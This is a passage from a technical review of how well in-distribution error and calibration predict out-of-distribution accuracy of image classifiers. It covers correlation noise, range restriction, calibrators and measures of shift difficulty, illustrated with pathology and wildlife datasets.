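Here M is the metric, I is ID error and O is OOD error. Substituting the three averages (0.44, 0.68 and 0.49) into the formula gives 0.12. This differs from 0.01 because the formula holds within one pair, not for averages of rank correlations over many pairs, but both values are small. The adjustment favours ID error because it attributes to ID error everything that the two metrics share. That seems fair, since ID error is easier to measure.

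Two other numbers did improve the prediction. One is the pretrained model's original ImageNet accuracy, which was among the strongest predictors after the adjustment and which developers can usually look up. But Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, found exceptions when they fine-tuned 100 pretrained models. EfficientNets, whose designers used an automated search to maximise validation accuracy, did worse on OOD data than their ImageNet accuracy suggested. Some newer training recipes for ResNets raised ImageNet accuracy but often lowered OOD accuracy after fine-tuning.

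The other is error on additional OOD datasets. In the six tasks with several datasets, Wenzel and colleagues averaged a model's error over the OOD datasets except the one whose error they wanted to predict. This average predicted OOD error better than ID error did, and it still added significant information after the adjustment. They call it the most reliable of the model selection methods they considered. For a tumour classifier, the equivalent is to leave one or two of the known hospitals out of training and measure error on their slides.

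### Four factors

Wenzel and colleagues also used factor analysis to see how many separate things the metrics measure. They built a table with one row per network and 16 columns: the six metrics on ID data, the same six averaged over OOD datasets, and four on corrupted images. Factor analysis approximates each column as a weighted sum of a few hidden variables, called factors:

column c ≈ λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + λₖfₖ

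The weights λ are called loadings. A loading near 1 or −1 means the column mostly follows that factor, and a loading near 0 means it hardly does. Some networks had losses as high as 10 billion, so the team first compressed the losses with a function that hardly changes small values and levels off at 10. They kept four factors, one for each eigenvalue of at least 1, which is the usual rule of thumb.

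The first factor covers error, loss and adversarial error, on both clean and corrupted ID images. OOD error and OOD loss also load heavily on it, which is why ID error predicts them at all. The second factor appears almost only in the OOD metrics, so it represents differences between models that ID tests barely detect, even with corruptions and attacks. ECE has a factor largely to itself, and so does demographic disparity.

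This agrees with the correlations, but the table pools networks from all the datasets, so part of the first factor may reflect differences in dataset difficulty, as in the pooling example above. The separate OOD factor is harder to explain this way, because a dataset that was simply harder would raise ID and OOD error together.

### Calibration on one distribution

ID calibration predicted neither OOD error nor OOD loss in Wenzel and colleagues' averages, but averaging obscured strong relations in opposite directions. Models with better ID calibration had clearly higher OOD accuracy on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, and clearly lower OOD accuracy on the satellite images of FMoW. A developer who doesn't know which case applies can't use ID calibration to choose the more accurate model.

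A hospital that plans to send low-confidence slides to a pathologist needs to know whether good ID calibration leads to good OOD calibration. Wenzel and colleagues correlated each metric's ID values with its own OOD values. The correlations were all moderately strong, with ECE's the weakest and adversarial error's the strongest. ECE was also the only metric for which corrupted images predicted OOD values significantly better than clean ones did. Measuring ECE on other OOD datasets gave even better predictions. Roschewitz and colleagues found that methods which improve calibration under shift often worsen it on ID data, which also suggests that ID calibration is an imperfect guide to OOD calibration.

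*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) provides a check with more recent models. It scores 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine measures, including ID accuracy, ID calibration error and relative OOD accuracy, which is OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. The OOD images were renditions such as sketches and silhouettes. Models with higher ID accuracy also kept a larger share of it on these images. Calibration error correlated significantly with relative OOD accuracy, though not with most of the other measures. The direction of that correlation depends on why the models differ, as three of the paper's comparisons show.

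| Change to the model | ID accuracy | ID calibration error | Relative OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers trained on a larger version of ImageNet | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.0046 → 0.0027 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
| A newer training recipe, called A2 | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.0044 → 0.0026 | 0.52 → 0.30 |
| Vision-language models such as CLIP instead of standard ones | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 | 0.56 → 1.00 |

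More training data improved both calibration and relative OOD accuracy. The A2 recipe improved calibration by about as much, but relative OOD accuracy fell by more than 40%. Vision-language models were far worse calibrated than their standard counterparts but lost no accuracy on average. ID accuracy would also have misled a developer in the last two comparisons, so it is the best ID metric only on average. Unlike Wenzel and colleagues, Hesse and colleagues used a single ID dataset and did not compute residuals, so their study only partly retests the ranking of metrics.

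### Calibration on several distributions

Calibration may be more informative when developers measure it separately on several distributions. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two hospitals. A classifier assigns each patient in a group a 0.9 probability of being ill. If 85% of these patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at the other, the classifier may be relying on a spurious feature, meaning one whose link to the illness differs between hospitals, such as marks that technicians leave on X-rays.

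Pooling data from several hospitals can hide miscalibration at each one. Suppose a marker agrees with the diagnosis for 90% of patients at one hospital and 80% at another of the same size. A classifier that uses only the marker and always has confidence 0.85 has an ECE of zero on the combined data, but 0.05 at each hospital. Its accuracy falls to 10% at a third hospital, where the marker agrees with the diagnosis for only 10% of patients. A classifier that doesn't use the marker, and has 75% accuracy and confidence 0.75 at every hospital, has an ECE of zero at all three.

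Wald and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers and normally distributed features. If there are more than twice as many training distributions as spurious features, and the distributions differ enough, a classifier calibrated on all of them must give every spurious feature zero weight. They then trained 300 models on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the correlation between colour and digit is reversed in the OOD test. Across these models, the average ECE over the training distributions had a Pearson correlation of −0.92 with OOD accuracy.

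On Camelyon17, training models to be calibrated at each source separately raised average accuracy at an unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%, although the original method's results had a standard deviation of 14.4 points between runs. On FMoW, it raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.6% to 44.2%.

Wenzel and colleagues tested the idea more broadly, with mixed results. In OfficeHome, models that were better calibrated on additional OOD datasets had lower error on the target dataset, but in DomainNet, which consists of images in six styles such as paintings and quick drawings, they had higher error. Wenzel and colleagues trained each model on one dataset and measured calibration on others, whereas Wald and colleagues trained on several distributions and measured calibration on those. Colored MNIST also suits the method especially well, because its designers built in one spurious feature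 whose correlation with the label reverses in the test data. The method seems most promising when developers have data from several sources and suspect such a feature. Since even a useless model can be well calibrated, Wald and colleagues suggest setting a minimum ID accuracy and choosing the model with the lowest average ECE among those that reach it.

### Why calibration and error can still rise together

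Several studies report that calibration and accuracy go together under shift, which seems to contradict Wenzel and colleagues. Minderer and colleagues tested image models from many families on ImageNet, on 75 artificially corrupted versions of it and on three sets of new images. Within each family, ECE and error had a strong positive correlation across models and test sets. For some families, a simple power law described the relation well:

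ECE = a × errorᵏ

But most of the variation in such a plot comes from the test sets. As images get blurrier, the same model makes more mistakes and its confidence usually doesn't fall fast enough, so error and ECE both rise. This is weak evidence about how error and ECE are related across models tested on the same images. Wenzel and colleagues held the dataset pair fixed and varied the model, as a developer choosing a model does.

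Naganuma and colleagues did vary the model, and found that larger models and more pretraining data lowered both error and ECE on OOD images. They measured both on OOD data, though, and a hospital that could measure ECE at the new site would already have the labels it needs to measure error there. Their result supports choosing a large pretrained model, but it doesn't show that ID calibration is a useful predictor of OOD error.

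Minderer and colleagues' findings on ID calibration are harder to reconcile with Wenzel and colleagues'. Among the model families Minderer and colleagues compared, those with the best ID calibration were also the best calibrated on several OOD datasets. Within most families, however, larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ID data but better calibrated under strong shifts, so ranking them by ID calibration would give the wrong order there. Wenzel and colleagues compared networks that differ in training settings as well as architecture, and tested many more kinds of shift. Both differences could weaken the relation between ID and OOD calibration.

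ECE doesn't always rise as shifts get harder. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image models are often underconfident, and that their ECE falls under stronger shifts even as their accuracy drops. Minderer and colleagues had already seen this in one model family and explained how it happens. For example, a model might have 90% accuracy and 80% average confidence on ID data. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 75% and its confidence to 74%, the gap shrinks from ten points to one. The model's confidence happens to match its accuracy more closely on the harder data, but the model hasn't become better at judging which of its predictions are wrong.

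The number of bins can also change the result. With few examples in a bin, chance alone creates a gap between accuracy and confidence. If a bin holds 50 slides, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 4.5 points when the model's true accuracy on such slides is 80%, and by about 1.6 points when it is 98%. Using more bins leaves fewer examples in each, which makes less accurate models look worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues found that, for one family of models, whether ECE rose or fell as error increased depended on the number of bins.

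They also asked which of two models is better when a user can reject low-confidence predictions at a fixed cost, as when a pathologist reviews uncertain slides. In one pair from the same family, one model had an error 8 points lower and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had the lower total cost as long as users rejected no more than about 70% of predictions. Other pairs gave similar results. So even a hospital that relies on confidence scores should probably prioritize error over calibration, unless the candidates are almost equally accurate.

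### Calibrators fitted on in-distribution data

After choosing a model, developers often correct its confidence with a calibrator. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all the model's raw scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. This changes the model's confidence but not its answers. Developers choose the number that gives the lowest loss on held-out ID data.

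*Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (Zou, Deng and Zheng, 2023) explains why this number may not suit OOD data. Wrong answers add far more to the loss than right ones, so the best number depends on the ratio of wrong to right answers. Their ImageNet network had a ratio of 0.27 on ID images, or about 79% accuracy. OOD data usually have a higher ratio and so need a larger cut in confidence.

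To fix this, they fitted a second calibrator on a harder subset of the same ID images, chosen so that the network got ten wrong for every one it got right. They then combined the two calibrators, giving more weight to the one for hard data when the network's average confidence on the new images was low. Computing that average requires no labels. The table gives the network's ECE in percent.

| OOD images | No calibrator | Temperature scaling on ID images | Mixture |
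|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet test, easiest version | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test, hardest version | 9.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Art and other renditions | 17.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| Sketches | 24.6 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

Temperature scaling on ID images reduced calibration error on every set, but much of the error remained on the harder ones. The mixture reduced it further on all but the easiest set, though ECE on ImageNet-A was still very poor at 38%. Spline, a more flexible calibrator, was riskier. Fitting it to ID data raised the average ECE on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 19% without correction to 34%.

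## How noisy the correlations are

Miller and colleagues found R² values near 0.99 on several dataset pairs, while Wenzel and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only about 0.49 between ID and OOD error. Some of this gap comes from the datasets, but a correlation also depends on the size of the test sets and the choice of models, even when the underlying relation stays the same.

### Sampling error in the test sets

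A test set is only a sample, so a model's measured accuracy differs a little from its true accuracy. With true accuracy p and n independent test examples, this sampling error has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Errors in the two accuracies scatter the models around the line and pull the correlation towards zero. Statisticians call this attenuation:

measured r ≈ true r × √(R_ID × R_OOD)

R is the reliability of a score, which is the variance of the models' true accuracies divided by that variance plus the sampling variance.

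Suppose a hospital compares models whose true accuracies are around 95% ID and 70% OOD, and has 10,000 ID examples but only 1,000 OOD examples.

| Data | Standard deviation of true accuracies | Standard deviation of sampling error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.5 points | 0.22 points | 0.84 |
| OOD | 2 points | 1.45 points | 0.66 |

Even if the true accuracies fell exactly on a line, the measured correlation would be about √(0.84 × 0.66) = 0.74.

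This calculation treats the models' sampling errors as independent, but all the models are tested on the same examples. If the 1,000 OOD examples happen to be unusually hard, every model's score drops, and a drop that all models share doesn't affect the correlation. Only the error that differs between models affects it, and this part can be small because image classifiers tend to misclassify the same images. If the correlation between any two models' patterns of right and wrong answers is 0.6, only 40% of the sampling variance differs between models, and the measured correlation rises from 0.74 to about 0.88. The shared error still matters for forecasting the level of accuracy, because it moves the whole line up or down.

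Real results show the same weakening in small test sets. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows anything abnormal. The training images came from four public collections and the OOD images from a fifth. They calculated the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on all 71,433 OOD images and on random subsets. The last column below comes from the attenuation formula, here 0.85 × √(n/(n + 108)), with 108 chosen to match the result for 100 images.

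| OOD images | Measured r | r from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 250 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 5,000 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The formula fits fairly well except at 1,000 images, where the measured correlation is much lower than expected. Someone with only 50 labelled X-rays from the new source would have seen a correlation half as strong as on the full set.

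Wrong labels add noise too. In iWildCam, many frames are labelled with an animal that appeared only in a neighbouring frame. When Miller and colleagues removed frames that had an animal label but in which a separate detector found no animal, R² rose by 0.01 or 0.02.

### Near-duplicate test examples

The formula for sampling error assumes independent examples. The OOD test set of Camelyon17-WILDS has 85,054 patches, but they come from only ten slides at one hospital. Patches from one slide show the same piece of tissue with the same staining, so a model that misreads one of them is more likely to misread the others. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective size of such a test set:

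effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of patches per slide, about 8,500, and ρ is the correlation between a model's successes on two patches from the same slide. If ρ is only 0.01, the effective size is about 990 patches, and if ρ is 0.1, it is about 100. With an effective size of 100, the standard deviation of the sampling error for a model with 80% accuracy would be 4 points, compared with 0.14 points for 85,054 independent patches.

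Miller and colleagues simulated the effect of duplicated test images with photographs of aeroplanes and cats from CIFAR-10 and a rebuilt version of it. They chose a set number of original images per class and made altered copies until each test set had 10,000 images. With one or two originals per class, the linear fit was very poor. As they increased the number of originals to several hundred, R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94. Duplicates in the training data did much less harm, and models trained on copies of only two images per class still gave an R² of 0.89.

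A hospital should therefore measure the size of its test set in slides or, better still, patients. A thousand patches from 50 patients are probably more informative than 10,000 patches from five.

### Random differences between training runs

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, give models with different scores. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) cites two seeds whose scores on the CIFAR-10 test differed by 1.3 points. The paper found that seeds which did well on one test set did no better than average on another. The models' true accuracies barely differed, and most of the variation was sampling error.

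This limits what one can learn from correlating ID and OOD scores across seeds. If the standard deviation is 0.05 points for the true accuracies and 0.2 points for the sampling errors, the ID scores have a reliability of 0.06. The measured correlation will then be close to zero, even on a dataset pair where ID and OOD accuracy fall close to a line across architectures.

Seeds sometimes matter more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that fine-tuned a language model several times, changing only the seed. The results varied between runs by roughly twice the usual sampling error. The benchmark was fixed and the models always chose their most likely next word, so the variation came from training. The paper concludes that the project had been reporting differences too small for its measurements to detect. An error bar based only on the number of test examples would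 have missed most of this variation.

To find out how much training noise contributes to the scatter, researchers can average several runs of each model. Miller and colleagues did this on Camelyon17 with ten seeds per model:

| Training method | R², single runs | R², average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuning models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Randomly altering colours, to mimic differences in staining | 0.77 | 0.95 |

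Averaging over random seeds did not reduce the scatter among the standard models, so seeds don't explain it. With altered colours, the linear fit was already much better, and averaging removed most of the remaining scatter. However, all the models in that last group had fairly high ID accuracy, and Miller and colleagues caution that weaker models might not follow the same trend.

### The number of models

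A correlation from a few models is imprecise even if every accuracy is exact, because another choice of models would have given a different value. The usual confidence interval relies on a transformation introduced by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

For n independent models, Fisher's z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). With r = 0.5 and nine models, z is 0.55 and its standard error is 0.41, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.25 to 1.35. Converting back to correlations gives an interval from −0.25 to 0.87. A correlation of 0.5 across nine models is therefore compatible with anything from a weak negative relation to a strong positive one.

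| Models | 95% interval if r = 0.5 | 95% interval if r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.25 to 0.87 | 0.77 to 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.94 to 0.96 |

Establishing a strong correlation takes far fewer models. The 39 models behind Miller and colleagues' result on household objects are plenty to establish a strong trend, but too few to tell a correlation of 0.4 from one of 0.6. With five training runs, as in the provenance-shift comparison from *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, the interval around a correlation of 0.5 would run from −0.68 to 0.96.

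Salaudeen and colleagues kept adding models until one more changed the correlation by less than 1%. This took about 1,010 models for VLCS, which combines photographs of five kinds of object from four collections, and 610 for Camelyon17. A correlation can meet this criterion for stability and still be imprecise, because many changes of less than 1% can add up, and near-copies of models already in the sample will make it look stable without adding much information.

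Fisher's interval has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the models are independent. Suppose a study trains 20 versions of each of 50 architectures, and versions of the same architecture get nearly the same scores. The 1,000 models then provide little more information than 50 independent ones would. With r = 0.5, Fisher's formula gives an interval of 0.45 to 0.55 for 1,000 models, but an accurate interval would be closer to 0.26 to 0.68.

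The settings in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel et al.) allow for about 650 networks per training dataset, but these come from only nine pretrained architectures. The 172 dataset pairs also overlap. For example, a network trained on one of the ten SVIRO datasets appears in nine pairs, one for each of the other datasets. Small differences between the study's average correlations, such as 0.49 for ID error and 0.44 for error on corrupted images, are therefore less certain than they would be if the networks and pairs were independent.

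One way to check for dependence is to test a result on unrelated architectures. Salaudeen and colleagues used some of their models to search for unusual subsets of the OOD data and others to measure the correlation on those subsets. When they kept each architecture family entirely in one group of models, the correlations weakened but their conclusions didn't change.

### A narrow range of ID accuracy

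Bland and Altman's warning about the range of the sample applies here to the models' ID accuracies. Suppose models follow a line with slope 1 on the probit scale, and their distances from it have a standard deviation of 0.05 probit units, or about 1.4 points at 80% OOD accuracy. If the ID accuracies have a standard deviation of s on the same scale, then

R² = s² / (s² + 0.05²)

The next table applies this to groups of models centred on 95% ID accuracy.

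| s | ID accuracy of the middle two thirds | R² | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 87.4% to 98.4% | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 0.20 | 92.6% to 96.7% | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 0.07 | 94.2% to 95.7% | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 0.03 | 94.7% to 95.3% | 0.26 | 0.51 |

The line and the scatter around it are the same in every row, so a forecast from the line would be equally accurate for all four groups. Only the correlation changes, because it depends on the size of the scatter relative to the differences between the models, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

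It probably accounts for part of the gap between the two studies. Miller and colleagues included many weak models, which spread the points over a wide range. Wenzel and colleagues started from nine good ImageNet models, whose average ID errors were between 10.1% and 14.5%, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 probit units, as in the third row. Their correlations also covered networks with very few training images or with only the last layer retrained, so the full range was wider. But on some dataset pairs nearly all the networks had similar ID accuracy, often close to 100%, so the points formed a vertical line.

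Wenzel and colleagues doubt that these ID tests were too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. They argue that if the tests had been too easy, the same architectures should have done best on every OOD dataset, but the order looked largely random. This counts against the idea that the networks differed in a single quality that the ID tests failed to detect. It doesn't rule out range restriction, because a narrow range of ID scores lowers the correlation whatever causes the scatter.

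Models' distance from the line doesn't depend on the range of ID accuracies, and it still differs between datasets. It is about a point on the CIFAR-10 rebuilds but can be tens of points on Camelyon17. Adding weaker models could raise the correlation on Camelyon17, but the OOD accuracy of a model with 95% ID accuracy would be just as uncertain. Range restriction can't explain every weak correlation, because some models with nearly equal ID accuracy do differ in OOD accuracy.

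The two studies also differ in the statistics they report and the dataset pairs they cover. An average rank correlation of 0.49 would correspond to an R² of about 0.24 if it were a single Pearson correlation, so the gap between the studies is larger than it looks. The probit scale explains little of this gap, since Miller and colleagues also found an R² of 0.98 on the ordinary scale for the rebuilt ImageNet test and one of the CIFAR-10 rebuilds. The choice of dataset pairs matters more. The values near 0.99 come from a table of pairs that had shown clear trends. Miller and colleagues reported weaker cases separately, such as Camelyon17 and a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise, where R² was 0.44.

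Wenzel and colleagues averaged over every pair. Some pairs showed clear lines, some vertical lines, and some formless clouds. On others, every network did very badly on the OOD data, so the OOD scores fell in a narrow range. Such a mixture can average about 0.5 even if few pairs have a correlation near 0.5, as it would with five pairs at 0.9 and five at 0.1. A developer could therefore expect a much stronger relation than the average if their data resemble one of the clear cases, and a much weaker one if their data resemble Camelyon17.

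### Outliers and pooled datasets

Some choices make a correlation look stronger than it is for the models people care about. A few very weak models can do this, and they usually inflate Pearson's coefficient more than Spearman's. Salaudeen and colleagues calculated both on their full OOD datasets:

| OOD data | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments, online comments labelled toxic or not | 0.98 | 0.90 |
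| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the Pearson and Spearman coefficients lead to the same conclusions about the direction of the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. The two can still differ on its strength. On VLCS, the Pearson correlation is 0.95, which gives an R² of 0.90 and suggests that ID accuracy almost entirely determines OOD accuracy. The Spearman correlation is only 0.61, so many pairs of models rank in a different order on OOD accuracy than on ID accuracy.

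The results for small subsets of VLCS suggest why. With only ten random OOD photographs, the Pearson correlation was 0.80 but Spearman's coefficient was 0.16. Ten photographs are enough to tell a nearly useless model from a good one but too few to rank hundreds of good models. A high Pearson correlation on so few photographs must therefore come mostly from large differences between models.

The correlation on Camelyon17 also varies a lot with the choice of models and hospital. The Pearson correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 correspond to R² values of 0.98 and 0.64, while Miller and colleagues got an R² of 0.40 with other models and a different set of OOD patches. A published R² for Camelyon17 is therefore a poor guide to the R² for another group of models.

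Pooling dataset pairs can not only reverse a trend but also create one where none exists. Suppose that on one pair the models average 95% ID and 85% OOD accuracy, and on a harder pair they average 75% and 50%. Within each pair, ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, OOD accuracies one of 4 points, and the two are unrelated. If both pairs have the same number of models, each group lies 10 points from the overall ID average and 17.5 points from the overall OOD average. The pooled correlation is then

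r = (10 × 17.5) / √[(10² + 2²) × (17.5² + 4²)] = 0.96

This correlation shows only that one pair is harder than the other, so it doesn't help anyone choose between models for either pair. Subtracting each pair's average accuracies before pooling would bring it back to zero. Pooling can also happen inside a single OOD dataset, where Salaudeen and colleagues found large groups of examples on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse.

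### What to report with a correlation

- Give the number of models and the number of architecture families, and say whether different seeds or unfinished versions of one model count separately.
- Give the range of ID accuracy and the typical distance from the line in percentage points.
- Report both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients, name the scale, and repeat the calculation without the weakest models.
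- State the size of both test sets in independent units, such as patients, slides or cameras, and compare the sampling error with the differences between models.
- Calculate a confidence interval by resampling whole architecture families and whole patients or slides.
- Show each dataset pair separately before averaging, including the pairs without a trend.

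## Measuring how hard a shift is, and the direct test of whether hardness matters

Suppose a hospital is choosing a classifier, and its stains and scanner are very unlike those used for the training slides. It would help to know whether ID accuracy is a worse guide to that choice than it would be at a more similar hospital. To find out, researchers need a measure of how hard a shift is, but the common measures can rank the same shifts differently.

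### Measures that need no labels

Some measures compare the OOD inputs with the training inputs. They need no labels from the new source, so a hospital could calculate them in advance. Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, tried two distance measures of this kind on eight drug-discovery datasets, in which models predict whether a molecule has a certain biological effect. They divided each dataset into ID and OOD parts in ten ways. For each OOD molecule, they averaged the distances to the five nearest training molecules.

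The first distance describes each molecule by 2,048 yes-or-no features of its structure:

Tanimoto distance = 1 − (features both molecules have / features at least one has)

If two molecules share 30 features and 70 features occur in at least one of them, the distance is 1 − 30/70 = 0.57. The second distance, the tree mover's distance, compares molecules as graphs of atoms and bonds.

The hardest split was different under each of the three measures. The hardest by Tanimoto distance was one that leaves no close relative of any OOD molecule in the training data. The hardest by graph distance was training on lighter molecules and testing on the heaviest fifth, perhaps because heavy molecules tend to have more atoms. The hardest by lost performance was one that holds out whole clusters of similar molecules. The two distances' rankings of the splits had a Spearman correlation of only 0.62. The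 Tanimoto ranking agreed well with the ranking by lost performance (about 0.9), and the graph distance ranking less well (about 0.7). A distance can therefore be a good guide to lost performance, but researchers need labelled OOD data from similar shifts to learn which distance to use.

Even a sensible distance measure may predict error poorly in a particular case. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) tests machine learning models that imitate climate simulations. It measures shift by energy distance, which compares the distances between points from different datasets with the distances between points from the same dataset. The correlation between energy distance and the growth in the models' error (on a log scale) ranged from 0.21 to 0.57, depending on the region, season and type of variable. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in that growth that energy distance accounted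 for, which was 4% to 32%.

Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, measure difficulty one image at a time. They train several copies of a network from different random seeds and average the probabilities that the copies give to each class. They then calculate the entropy of the result,

entropy = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

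where pⱼ is the averaged probability of class j. If all the copies are certain of the same class, the entropy is 0. If they are evenly split between two classes, it is 0.69. Averaging it over the course of training gives the image's confusion score. In the table, CIFAR-10.1 is the first rebuilt CIFAR-10 test and CIFAR-10.2 the second.

| Test set | Average confusion score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
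| CIFAR-10, original test | 0.357 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.550 | 71% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.538 | 69% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.640 | 57% |

The first rebuild is harder by confusion score, and the second is harder by accuracy. Each has only about 2,000 images, so chance could explain a difference of two points. The confusion score can also understate difficulty, because it stays low when all the copies confidently make the same mistake. Şimşek and colleagues give the example of planes photographed against the sea, a background that networks associate with ships.

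### Corruption severity and lost accuracy

Researchers who corrupt images artificially can set the difficulty, usually on a scale of five severity levels. But the same level can raise error by very different amounts. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) added noise of ten strengths to regions of CIFAR-10 images. As the noise got stronger, the classifier's error climbed steeply when the region was large but hardly changed when it was small. The classifier used a method that adapts to new data as they arrive, so an ordinary classifier might respond differently.

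The most direct measure is how much accuracy a model loses, which is what a hospital ultimately cares about. One can subtract OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, or divide that difference by ID accuracy to get the normalised gap:

normalised gap = (ID accuracy − OOD accuracy) / ID accuracy

The two versions can give very different results. RxRx1 consists of microscope images of cells in 1,139 classes, and its OOD images come from other experimental batches. DeiT has an accuracy of 7.5% on the ID images and 6.1% on the OOD images. This loss of 1.4 points is 19% of its ID accuracy, so the normalised gap is 0.19. On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, DeiT also loses 1.4 points, but from 72.5%, so the normalised gap is only 0.02.

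The normalised gap has its own problems. It depends on the model as well as the data. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, the gap is 0.31 for DeiT and 0.49 for DenseNet169, an older convolutional network. It can also be negative, as it is for one transformer that does slightly better on iWildCam's OOD photographs than on the ID ones. Finally, it isn't adjusted for chance accuracy. A classifier that fell from 97.8% accuracy to random guessing would have a gap of just 0.49 on Camelyon17, which has two classes, but a gap near 1 on a task with hundreds of classes.

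A loss of accuracy also doesn't prove that the distribution has changed much, since the new examples may just be harder. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* checks this for the first CIFAR-10 rebuild by adding half of the new images to the training data and testing on the other half. If the new images had come from a very different distribution, the extra training data should have helped. The VGG network, which had lost about eight points on the rebuild, improved only from 84.9% to 85.1% in one attempt and 85.4% in another. This is weak evidence, because the 1,010 added images made up just 2% of the training data, and sampling error on the remaining images was about one point.

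### The test across ten tasks

In an appendix to *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel and colleagues directly tested whether difficulty matters. They found no obvious way to measure the distance between distributions, so they used the normalised gap to measure difficulty. For each of their ten tasks, they averaged ID and OOD accuracy over all dataset pairs, models and training settings, and calculated the gap from these averages. They then rescaled the gaps so that the easiest task had difficulty 0 and the hardest 1.

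For each ID metric, they plotted its correlation with OOD error against this difficulty. If harder shifts made ID metrics less useful, the curves should have fallen from left to right. Wenzel and colleagues saw no clear pattern. They call the results noisy and the correlations, to their surprise, "rather independent of the task difficulty". ID error was the best predictor at most difficulty levels. (Their sentence about this has "ID error" twice, where the second must mean OOD error.)

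The test covers only the ranking of models. Harder shifts lower accuracy by definition, since difficulty is measured by the accuracy lost. The result suggests that expecting a large drop is not in itself a reason for a developer to stop using ID error to choose between models.

### Four patterns behind the correlations

A correlation near zero can arise in several ways, so it helps to look at the scatter plots themselves. Wenzel and colleagues describe four typical patterns, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis:

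- Rising line: models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. An example is training on DomainNet's clip art and testing on its sketches.
- Vertical line: the models have nearly the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, but very different OOD accuracies. This happens when models train on PACS sketches and are then given photographs.
- Flat line: ID accuracies vary, but OOD accuracy is close to zero for every model. Models trained on DomainNet's infographics, for instance, learn almost nothing that helps with its quick drawings.
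- Cloud: both accuracies vary, with hardly any relation between them. One pair of camera locations in Terra Incognita looks like this.

The vertical line is a case of underspecification, in which the training data and ID test don't determine how a model will behave on other data. None of the 172 plots showed a clear falling line, which would have meant that models with higher ID accuracy were systematically worse on OOD data. Wenzel and colleagues therefore still recommend maximising ID accuracy, even though developers often can't use it to choose among several good models.

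The pattern mostly depends on the task. Nearly all pairs in DomainNet and OfficeHome show a rising line, as do the single pairs from FMoW, iWildCam and RxRx1. Almost all SVIRO pairs form vertical lines, as does the single pair from Camelyon17. Terra Incognita has only flat lines and clouds. PACS and VLCS have both rising and vertical lines.

The plots show only networks trained on a full dataset with all weights adjustable. The correlations cover a wider range of networks, so a task whose plots show vertical lines could still have a moderate correlation.

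### Similar gaps with different patterns

If difficulty decided the pattern, tasks of similar difficulty should show similar patterns. Wenzel and colleagues do not make this comparison, but we can calculate each task's gap from the average errors they publish for DeiT. These gaps come from one architecture with well-chosen settings, so they differ somewhat from the gaps in the paper's own test. The probit drop is the difference between ID and OOD accuracy on the probit scale.

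| Task | ID accuracy | Points lost | Normalised gap | Probit drop | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 72.5% | 1.4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Rising |
| Camelyon17 | 97.8% | 13.4 | 0.14 | 1.00 | Vertical |
| FMoW | 53.2% | 7.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 | Rising |
| RxRx1 | 7.5% | 1.4 | 0.19 | 0.11 | Rising |
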